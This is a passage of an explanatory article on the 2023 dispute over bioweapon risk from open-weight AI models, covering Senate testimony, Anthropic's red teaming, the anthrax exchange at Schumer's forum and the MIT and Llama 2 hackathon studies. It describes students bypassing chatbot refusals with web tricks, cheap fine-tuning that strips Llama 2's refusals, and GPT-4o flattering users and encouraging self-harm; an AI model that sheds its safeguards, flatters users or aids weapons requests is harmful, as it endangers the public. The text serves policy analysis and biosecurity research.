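# Bioweapon arguments against open AI model weights: the 2023 dispute, the open-source response and the effect on later law

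## Open model weights and why biology entered the argument

The dispute over bioweapons and open model weights began in 2023 and concerns whether AI developers should let anyone download the large language models they train. Some developers, biosecurity researchers and United States senators argued that published models would help people make biological weapons. Open-source developers and many academics answered that the models added little to what a person could already find on the internet. In the same period, legislators in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento were drafting their first rules for advanced AI and had to decide how to treat models that developers give away.

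### Weights, open and closed

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts many times to make the predictions better. The dispute starts with LLaMA, whose largest version has 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) reports that this version was trained on 1.4 trillion word pieces. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training its successor, Llama 2, would have cost around $6 million in rented computing. The leading models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But the finished weights are files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

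An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model stays under its developer's control, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. But some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost, and some open-weight licences forbid particular uses. Open-weight is a looser standard than open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without their training code, so they usually don't meet the definition of open source used for software. Meta still called them open source, as did many people on both sides of the dispute.

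Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machine, which matters to a hospital or a bank that may not send its records to an outside company. They can also adapt it to a language that the original developer neglected and study it in ways that a closed service rules out. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them, and that built-in filters prevent some research, such as simulations of how people really talk online. Some studies, such as tracing a model's biases to their origin, require the training data as well as the weights. Open weights also have a political benefit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among their advantages that they spread the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories.

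A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model after release. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend an account, correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, whose downloads grew to more than 3 million a month. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies if a similar fault had been found in them.

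Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies on private disks. A developer can also publish a version that corrects a flaw, but Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that anyone exploiting the flaw has every reason to keep the old version. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, do little to make up for this because anyone who holds the weights can remove them cheaply.

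Closed models are not necessarily safe, because users also find ways around their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues say any comparison of open and closed models should examine how well those safeguards work. Thieves might also copy a closed model's weights, and the developer would then lose the same control it would have given up by releasing them.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, case by case, under a licence that excluded commercial use. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a link to the model on the forum 4chan, and copies spread from there.

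On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. They acknowledged that open access lets a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed development threatens to entrench the big technology firms. But they argued that, at least for the time being, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively when abuse occurred. They were concerned about spam, fraud, malware, harassment, invasions of privacy and sexual imagery, and did not mention biological weapons.

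Biological weapons entered the argument in the summer of 2023. In June, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, published *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, an early survey of the problem, and in July witnesses raised the subject before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee. Biology displaced fraud as the leading example partly because developers cannot take back a model once they release its weights, so they have to weigh the worst plausible consequence, and a pandemic is about as bad as any. If a published model makes spam worse, filters improve and the damage stays limited. An infectious agent spreads by itself, which is why Sandbrink (2023) thought that biological risks might exceed chemical ones. Past weapons programmes also seemed to have failed for lack of expertise, which people use language models to get.

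On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights were free for research and commercial use. The company reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama model. In *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (2023), it also argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers would stress-test the models and find problems faster than Meta's staff could alone. Later that year, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, the British government held an international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November, and European Union negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act on 8 December.

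### The stages of a biological attack

How much a text model could help an attacker depends on which parts of an attack are difficult. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain from a malicious or misguided intention to the release of a living agent, with several conversions along the way, from an idea to data and from data to something alive. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides the process more simply into planning stages and physical stages. Broadly, an attacker has to plan, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and deliver it. All of these have to succeed, so help with one stage matters only as far as the attacker can manage the rest.

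A text model can help most with planning. It can pull together scattered literature and explain it at a beginner's level. Sandbrink adds that, unlike a search engine, it can raise considerations the user did not know to ask about. In the later stages it can only give advice. It can answer questions about acquisition and suggest why an experiment went wrong, but the user still has to obtain regulated materials and a laboratory, and someone has to carry out the next attempt. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some experts still consider equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures serious barriers for a novice.

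Much therefore depends on production, and much of production depends on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from text. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for it was "we can know more than we can tell". Nearly a decade before LLaMA, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) used the idea in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* to challenge the fear that cheap DNA synthesis and online genetic data would soon let amateurs build pathogens. They looked at student teams in a synthetic biology competition, who had supervision from senior scientists and strong incentives to succeed. One student who had planned to split their time between modelling and the laboratory gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. Participants in a workshop the researchers held compared the problem to building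 aircraft: manufacturers use standard, well-understood parts, but this has not enabled members of the public to build and fly a plane.

There are, however, different kinds of tacit knowledge. Jefferson and colleagues call some of it weak, meaning that nobody has written it down but somebody could, like the small adjustments that make a published protocol work. Somatic knowledge is physical skill that comes only with practice. Collective knowledge arises when specialists from different fields work together. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to lower the barriers posed by weak and collective knowledge, because a model can put unwritten tips into words and draw on many disciplines at once, but to do little about somatic knowledge, at least until laboratory robots improve. Biology does take skill, but that doesn't settle how much of the skill a sufficiently good model could supply.

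The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, under a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology. It failed partly because he could not get a laboratory procedure to work, even though he had the protocols. Sceptics can take this as evidence that documents are not enough. Sandbrink argued instead that the scientist might have succeeded with an assistant to give him tailored instructions and help him troubleshoot. Both inferences are reasonable, and the case does not show which is right, because the cult had no such assistant and also failed for other reasons.

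Specialists still disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Chemistry is an imperfect stand-in for work with living organisms, but the example counts against the idea that only institutions can pass on this sort of skill. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues instead that analysts overrate written knowledge and underrate the difficulty of joining the stages into a working whole. More recently, *LLM Novice Uplift on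 Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models often reached expert level or better, but it tested only tasks done at a computer, not the physical skills needed in a laboratory.

### Claims about present models and claims about future ones

The strongest case for restriction concerns future models, whether or not Llama 2 is dangerous. The argument is that capabilities are rising, and at some point a model will be able to guide a person of modest training through work that now takes a specialist. If a developer publishes that model, neither the developer nor a government can undo the decision, and safeguards will not hold. Seger and colleagues add that openness will help defenders less than it does with ordinary software, where outsiders find a bug and a patch fixes it, because flaws in these models are slow to research and hard to repair. They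 also think developers can obtain many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. They conclude that some highly capable models should stay closed, at least at first.

The strongest argument for publishing weights starts from what an attacker can already do. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from 2023, states that even non-experts do not need AI tools to find the foundational information for causing biological harm. The only risk that counts against publication is then the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what the web and closed models already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing studies had not shown this risk to be significant for biology. If information is not the main obstacle, safeguards at later stages, such as screening DNA orders, offer stronger protection,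 and they work whether or not the attacker used a model. Restricting weights, by contrast, does immediate harm because researchers lose access and a handful of companies decide what everyone else's software may do.

These two arguments conflict less than the exchanges of 2023 suggested, because they are often about different models. An experiment can address whether Llama 2 helps people towards a weapon, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, but any claim about a later model is a forecast. A reader could accept both positions, since Seger and colleagues allowed that the AI of 2023 was arguably still below the threshold for the most extreme risks, and Meta defended openness for "today's AI models", a qualification it repeated several times in the Llama 2 announcement.

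Much of the quarrel came from moving between claims about current models and claims about future ones without saying so. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran an exercise with Llama 2, which they describe in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, and concluded that publishing the weights of "future, more capable foundation models" would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers had safeguarded the models. Kapoor and colleagues objected that accurate information about such pathogens was already public. This is a good reply about Llama 2, but it has less force against a model that could coach a beginner through the laboratory work. The exercise with Llama 2 could not show that such a model was coming.

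People also disagreed about when to regulate. If a dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are released, a rule that waits for proof of danger comes too late. But a rule based on a forecast burdens harmless models until the forecast comes true, and the forecast may be wrong about how long that will take. People who fully agreed about Llama 2 could still disagree about which kind of rule was better.

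In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put extra safeguards on new closed models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. By that estimate, open-weight models about as capable as the ones that had worried the three companies were due by 2026. Researchers could therefore test the forecast about future models sooner than many had expected.

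## Testimony and policy papers that put the bioweapon case to lawmakers

The United States Senate heard the forecast about future models in July 2023, seven weeks after Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, sent Meta their letter about fraud and other abuse. Their main evidence about LLaMA itself was that it would write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT would not. This showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but it was little evidence of harm, since a fraudster can write such a note unaided.

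The two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law asked Meta nine questions. One was whether the company had any policy for withholding a model that was highly capable at particular tasks or larger than a certain size. Such a threshold seems hard to set with spam as the example, but biology offered a clearer place to set one.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

A week after Meta released Llama 2, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard three witnesses. They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to a closed model called Claude; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning; and Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley. Nobody from Meta or an open-source project testified.

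Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply it. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, reported that they could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place.

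Amodei based the extrapolation on a rough formula, which measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency roughly doubled every year. Together, his low figures give about sixfold growth a year (2 × 1.4 × 2) and his high ones give twentyfold (5 × 2 × 2). That compounds to 32-fold over two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the high rate.

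These large numbers measure the inputs to a model, and the testimony does not show how many laboratory problems a 32-fold increase would solve. Amodei relied on his experience since 2018 that capabilities rise smoothly as inputs grow. That pattern was a good guide to AI in general but a weaker one to particular biological tasks, some of which depend on manual skill. The period he named ended in July 2026. By then, three leading developers, including Anthropic, had said they could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

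The timeline varied even during the hearing. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that they might be closer. Near the end, Amodei told Hawley that he would aim to have rules in place by 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) led with the alarm in both parties.

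Amodei said little about open weights in his written testimony. He noted that bad actors could get around a careful company by building their own AI, stealing it, or repurposing an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. He recommended that all new models, open or closed, pass a battery of safety tests before release. But his forecast mattered a good deal for open models, because he said the danger would arrive if safeguards were missing, and a developer that publishes weights cannot keep its safeguards in place.

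Blumenthal raised the subject of open models in his last round of questions. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Amodei thought the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and, on a narrow view, was not sure he had an objection. But he worried that open models were getting bigger, which he called "a very dangerous path". He said that developers lose control of a model once they release it. He allowed that somebody might find a way to publish weights with safeguards that are harder to remove, and thought Congress should challenge the advocates of open release to do so.

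Bengio went further, though his bluntest remark answered a question from Blumenthal about threats to elections, not biology. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), published by Tech Policy Press, he said that anyone could cheaply retrain a published model to act as an internet troll. One immediate fix, he said, was "to avoid releasing more of these pre-trained large models", which governments could bring about because so few companies were able to make them. When the subject came up again, he was more measured, calling himself a staunch advocate of open source and saying that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. He wanted the government to define a dangerous system, keep the definition up to date, and have developers evaluate models against it before release.

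*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) proposed to senators that only licensed people and organisations should have access to the weights of models beyond some critical threshold of competence. To show that non-experts could already misuse AI, Bengio cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, run without a control group, in which people had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice about pandemic pathogens. Because GPT-4 is a closed model, the example was as much evidence of how poorly a closed model's safeguards worked as of the danger of publishing weights.

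Russell argued from liability. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, nobody would think that a warning on the packet absolved the seller. He said the open-source community had to start thinking about whether it should be liable for releasing things that were "ripe for misuse". The analogy helps to decide who is liable once everyone agrees that a product is hazardous, but people disagreed about whether language models were hazardous in this way. Still, liability has an advantage over a ban because the government doesn't have to predict what models will be able to do. A developer confident that its model gives no more help than a search engine could publish it and accept the risk of being held liable.

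Russell's other proposal was harder to reconcile with open weights. He wanted regulators to recall from the market any system that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Anthropic could comply by switching Claude off, but Meta could not do the same with Llama 2, so the threat of a recall would mainly discourage developers from publishing model weights.

Hawley, however, said the true nightmare was a world in which "one or two or three corporations" controlled AI, and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10% of the company. This fear counted against keeping the most capable weights closed, since that would leave them with companies of this kind. Bengio recognised the problem in his written testimony. He suggested that the law should require a substantial share of the licensed organisations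 to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or public-interest objectives, but he did not explain how this would work.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it withheld

The day after the hearing, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a short account of the research behind Amodei's claim. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with a version of the company's model that lacked the public service's monitoring and enforcement. They found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. It did so often in some of the areas they studied, though not in most, and larger models seemed to do better.

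From this Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor "relative to solely having internet access", and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It thought both effects were "likely small today" and growing fairly fast. But in the same post it listed comparing language models with a search engine as a very important future experiment. So when Amodei spoke to the Senate, the claim that models gave people more help than the internet did was an expert judgement, and Anthropic reported no measurement of it.

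More detail came out in December at a forum on catastrophic risks held by Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) described the work his biosecurity firm had done for Anthropic and other developers. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole course of an attack and asked each one at least ten times, because a model gives different answers to the same question. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

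To look for a trend, Casagrande's team also worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse in a run of more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. Casagrande wrote that if the team had done the study a year earlier, they would probably have concluded that the risk was low. This supports the extrapolation better than anything in Amodei's testimony, because it tracks answers to biological questions rather than just computing power. But it covers a year at most, and making a working weapon takes more than correct answers.

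Casagrande himself told Schumer that red teaming alone could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would have supplied it just as well. He called it a major shortcoming that nobody had yet done a comparison large enough to find out.

The choice of testers also limits what this kind of test can show. At the July hearing Blumenthal praised Anthropic for using world-class experts and mentioned another company that had apparently relied on graduate students. Experts are the right people to find out what information a model can provide, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. The attacker in Amodei's scenario is not very good at either. The information an expert gets from a model in 150 hours is probably closer to the most anyone could get from it than to what a beginner would get.

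Anthropic did not publish the questions, the model's answers, the scores on its quantitative evaluations, or the steps the model could fill in. Amodei told the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings to any who wanted more. He added that the officials and research institutes already briefed had all found the results disquieting. Anthropic had good reason for the secrecy, because a list of the difficult steps with correct answers would be useful to an attacker. But people outside the briefings, including the open-source developers whose releases were at issue, could not check the conclusion.

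The conclusion came from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's paid model competed with free ones, and rules that made open release difficult would have burdened its rivals more. That interest can't fully explain the conclusion, because the finding was about Anthropic's own product, and Amodei told the subcommittee that rigorous testing standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. The financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it does make the missing data more important.

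In its biology research, Anthropic reported that changes to training made its model less willing to give harmful answers, and that automated filters made it harder to collect the many accurate pieces of information an attacker would need. Both safeguards work best while the developer controls the model. The company therefore suspected that if someone released the weights of a capable enough base model, bad actors could adapt them and extract harmful biological capabilities. It did not describe any experiment testing this.

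In a later post from its red team, Anthropic explained that it had put biology first because of the potential consequences. It acknowledged that people might be sceptical of this choice, since large language models are general-purpose and raise many other security problems.

### Anthrax at the Senate forum

The best-known exchange of the dispute took place behind closed doors on 13 September 2023, when Schumer and three other senators brought together about two dozen technology leaders and critics for the first of his AI forums. Most of the Senate attended, and each speaker had three minutes. An attendee told Fortune (2023) that Zuckerberg raised the question of closed and open-source models, while Elon Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt talked about existential risks. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should engage with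 AI to support both innovation and safeguards. He defended open source to reporters on economic grounds, saying it "helps level the playing field" (Fortune, 2023).

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology, then challenged him. Business Insider reconstructed the exchange the following week from one person familiar with the forum and two senators who attended. Harris said he had asked engineers to take Llama 2 for a "test drive", and that after some prompting it had produced a detailed walkthrough for making anthrax as a weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that YouTube had no such guides, and that even if it did, they would not match the detail and guidance Llama 2 gave. One of the senators recalled it as one of the few moments in the meeting that made people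 take notice, but the senators did not pursue it, and the next speaker began.

Politico gave a different account in March 2024. As retold in Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search, and people in the room burst out laughing. An anonymous official said "it wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Benzinga, which produced its article partly with an automated tool, wrote that Zuckerberg had debunked the claim.

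In both versions, Harris accused Llama 2 of giving help with a biological weapon and Zuckerberg answered that the information was already online. *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, a podcast by Harris, Barcay and Raskin, confirms at least that Harris criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. The versions differ on whether Zuckerberg named YouTube or Google, whether he only asserted that the information was there or looked it up, and how the audience reacted. Business Insider deserves more weight on the details because it published within days and drew on three people. The reported reactions may not conflict, since some people in a crowded room can laugh at an exchange that others find alarming.

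None of this shows whether Llama 2's instructions were any good. A specialist would have had to read them and the search results, and judge whether either would help an untrained person. Nobody published the model's answer or Zuckerberg's search results. It is also unclear from Business Insider's account whether the engineers used Llama 2 as Meta had released it or a version without its safeguards.

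There is some reason to doubt the more alarming reading. In July Amodei had said that the most capable models could fill in the difficult steps, but not reliably, and Llama 2 was weaker than those models. If its instructions were complete and correct, the most likely explanation is that they were scattered around the internet, in which case Zuckerberg had a point. If they only sounded convincing, Harris had shown only that the model would discuss the subject. People familiar with Meta readily conceded this, telling Business Insider that any language model above a certain size would do the same unless its developer restricted it.

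Zuckerberg's reply was also less conclusive than the laughter made it seem, because a page found through a search cannot answer follow-up questions or point out a mistake, which was the advantage Harris claimed for the model. Anthrax was an awkward example for both of them because it does not normally spread from person to person, and contagion was what had made biology seem so much worse than fraud.

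### Two proposals for rules

Days before the forum, Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep the licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The senators also wanted to let people sue over harm caused by AI and to use export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries.

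The framework did not mention open weights or biological weapons, but several of its parts would have affected open developers more than closed ones. A company that publishes a model can test it beforehand as well as anyone, but it will hear about few later incidents because it cannot see what people do with their copies. A strict limit on transferring advanced models to China would be a bigger problem, coming close to a ban on publishing them, because anyone in the world can download a public file. The senators left such questions for the drafting of a bill. Some large companies already opposed licensing, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke against it at the forum.

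At the end of September, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, published the fullest policy case for holding back some weights, written by Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and their colleagues. Their argument concerned later models, and they explicitly did not say that existing ones were too risky to publish. This position was close to Amodei's in July and much more cautious than Harris's remarks about Llama 2.

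Seger and colleagues asked developers to assess a model's risks rigorously before deciding whether to publish it. They thought the assessment should cover what the model could do at release and after others had fine-tuned it. This standard is demanding because developers have to anticipate other people's changes, but an assessment that ignored those changes would miss the main difference between open and closed models. Seger and colleagues also wanted developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on which components of a model to release and when, since a company can publish its code or training data without the weights. If voluntary measures failed and the stakes were high enough, they thought governments should impose liability rules, licences or fines.

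The paper did not specify the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A law would need that threshold, a test for it and somebody to run the test, and Amodei had told the Senate that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy. On biological risks, Seger and colleagues relied on other people's research, including the MIT exercise that Bengio had cited. A critic of the bioweapon argument soon went through their citations one by one.

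## Demonstrations without a control group

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, conceived the hour-long classroom exercise that Bengio cited to the Senate and that Seger and colleagues relied on two months later. In October 2023, Esvelt and another group of colleagues published a second exercise, which used Llama 2. Several of the people involved also worked at SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that researches ways to prevent catastrophic pandemics. In both exercises, people questioned chatbots about how to obtain a dangerous virus. Neither exercise had a control group of people who attempted the same task without a chatbot.

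### An hour with chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes a session of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without graduate-level scientific training formed three groups of three or four. The students had no technical background in the life sciences, but they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Each group shared one computer, on which it could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and use various other chatbots, some of them open-source. The students could also use search engines on their own devices.

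By the end of the hour the chatbots had named four viruses, outlined how laboratories produce such viruses, pointed to published protocols and mentioned that some DNA suppliers do not screen their orders. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer two of the groups, which got past the refusals with tricks they had found on the web, but never refused the third.

Each group then reported what it had found, and Soice and colleagues wrote the paper from these reports. They called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and they kept no detailed records. Readers therefore can't tell which chatbot gave which answer, how many wrong answers came with the right ones, or how much the students got from a search engine. The exercise also provides little evidence about open weights in particular, because the groups used both open and closed models.

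Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, but attributed this more to the lack of public knowledge about which viruses would spread than to the chatbots themselves. The session could not test that explanation, because nobody had time to ask a chatbot for help with an actual protocol. They saw little need to ask, since the published instructions were already so detailed. If so, a chatbot helps by finding and explaining documents that are already public, and the students could also have used search engines for that.

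The paper recommended that independent experts test any model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access, that DNA suppliers screen every order, and that developers leave the most dangerous research out of their training data. Soice and colleagues estimated that removing less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They did not ask developers to keep weights closed, and their third proposal could even make open release safer, because the released model would not have been trained on the dangerous research.

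Other people soon cited the exercise for more than it had shown. The Decoder's article *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* described it as a field study by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities". Nobody in the exercise had created a virus, and its connection was to Cambridge, Massachusetts, not the University of Cambridge. A later forum post, *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, listed it among the evaluations that found AI assistance can improve attempts to plan a biological attack. The exercise could not have found that, because every group had AI assistance and there was no group without it for comparison.

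### The Llama 2 hackathon

Gopal and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a developer published the weights of a highly capable model with excellent safeguards. No such model existed, so they tried to simulate one with Llama 2. Llama 2 might answer a dangerous question that sounded innocent, but they expected it to refuse an openly malicious one. If participants asked only openly malicious questions, its refusals could stand in for those of a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. Llama 2 lacked the future model's greater abilities, so they proposed to extrapolate from its answers to more complete and accurate ones.

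Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people through professional networks at MIT and around Boston. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not in virology. Their task was to work out how feasible it would be to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because people today have some immunity from exposure to its descendants. After talking to virologists and other specialists, they estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

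Participants played a bioterrorist who openly stated his intentions. They questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model side by side, used either answer to decide what to ask next, and searched the web when needed. Base was the chat model with Meta's safeguards. Spicy was a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything and the team had trained further on virology papers. The outside developers' fine-tuning cost about $200 and the team's about $20, compared with the millions of dollars needed to train Llama 2 from scratch.

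Of the 17 participants, 11 followed the instructions closely and asked only openly malicious questions. Base almost always refused them, and after one refusal it often refused later questions that touched on dangerous knowledge but weren't openly malicious. Spicy nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant said Spicy was much more helpful.

The team measured participants' progress by privately mapping several routes to the virus, listing the key information each route required, and checking the chat logs against the list. Participants had one to three hours. None gathered enough information for any route, though one came very close, and several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills.

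Whenever participants had missed something important, the researchers asked Spicy about it themselves, and they reported that it could answer every time. They also found that Spicy could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. But a person who can spot a model's errors in virology already has much of the expertise that the model is supposed to supply. The participants lost considerable time to invented facts and references. One wrote that the papers the models named were often fake but still made a good starting point for a search.

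The hackathon gives much stronger support to one of Gopal and colleagues' two conclusions, that safeguards are trivial to remove once a developer has released the weights. The study had a control for this question, since participants put malicious requests to the same underlying model with and without its safeguards, and it complied only without them. A sample of 17 people is enough to show a difference that stark. *Public Safety*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, accepts this point but notes that people get around the safeguards of closed models too.

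Even here, Gopal and colleagues claimed more than they had tested, since they extended the point to future models "no matter how robustly safeguarded". The hackathon tested only one kind of safeguard, training a model to refuse. Esvelt's earlier paper proposed a different one, leaving dangerous research out of the training data. Someone who removes a model's refusals can extract whatever it learned in training, but there would be less to extract if the training data had left out that research.

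Gopal and colleagues also concluded that sufficiently capable future models will help malicious actors cause pandemics unless developers safeguard them properly. This may well be true, but the hackathon provides little evidence for it, because the team tested only one generation of models and so could not show a trend. They had to rely on the general history of AI for evidence that later models would be more capable and make fewer mistakes. When Casagrande described his firm's tests to the Senate forum in December, he could at least compare models with simulated versions from up to a year earlier.

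They expected readers to object that all this information was already available online or in print, and replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that a model explains difficult material to non-experts and saves them from searching through many pages, so they can quickly judge whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". On this account, the danger is partly that more people would try. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the hackathon could not test it either, because the participants were role-playing.

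### Liability for catastrophes

Gopal and colleagues thought that avoiding the spread of weights would be necessary, though not sufficient, to prevent catastrophic misuse of future models. They made open-source software themselves, and wrote that they profoundly regretted the finding. They proposed a narrow law on liability and insurance rather than a ban, and thought it would work better than broad legislation such as the European Union's AI Act.

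They thought existing proposals would hold the wrong party liable. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and publishes the result, and a terrorist uses that version to start a pandemic. They expected the draft AI Act at the time to make the stranger liable but not the company, even though the stranger might be impossible to identify and could not pay for the damage.

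Gopal and colleagues proposed that lawmakers define a catastrophe by its deaths or economic damage, for example as some fraction of the toll of Covid-19. A developer that released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would be liable for foreseeable damage above that level, whoever caused it. They compared this to nuclear power law, which makes a plant's owner pay for an accident regardless of fault. They also allowed for a cap on total liability, as in the American Price-Anderson Act.

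Developers would also have to buy insurance. Liability alone would be a weak deterrent, because a pandemic would do more damage than any company could pay for, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has no reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets. Insurers would have an incentive to assess the risk in advance. Gopal and colleagues expected them to charge more for models with more biological capability, and developers to pay for good independent testing to lower their premiums. Insurance would be free if testers found no feasible path to a catastrophe.

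The proposed law had an advantage over the licensing schemes that senators were considering, because the government would not have to decide in advance which models were too dangerous to publish. But insurers would have to judge that danger to set premiums. They normally use records of past losses, and there were none of this kind, so they would have to rely on the same disputed forecasts. Another weakness was that the law applied only to the spread of weights. It would not have covered a company whose closed service had helped a terrorist, even though the students in Esvelt's first exercise had got much of what they wanted with closed models available to them.

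### The substitution and blocker principles

The most detailed criticism of this research came from 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people concerned about AI risk. *Propaganda or Science* proposed two conditions that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of bioweapons should have to meet.

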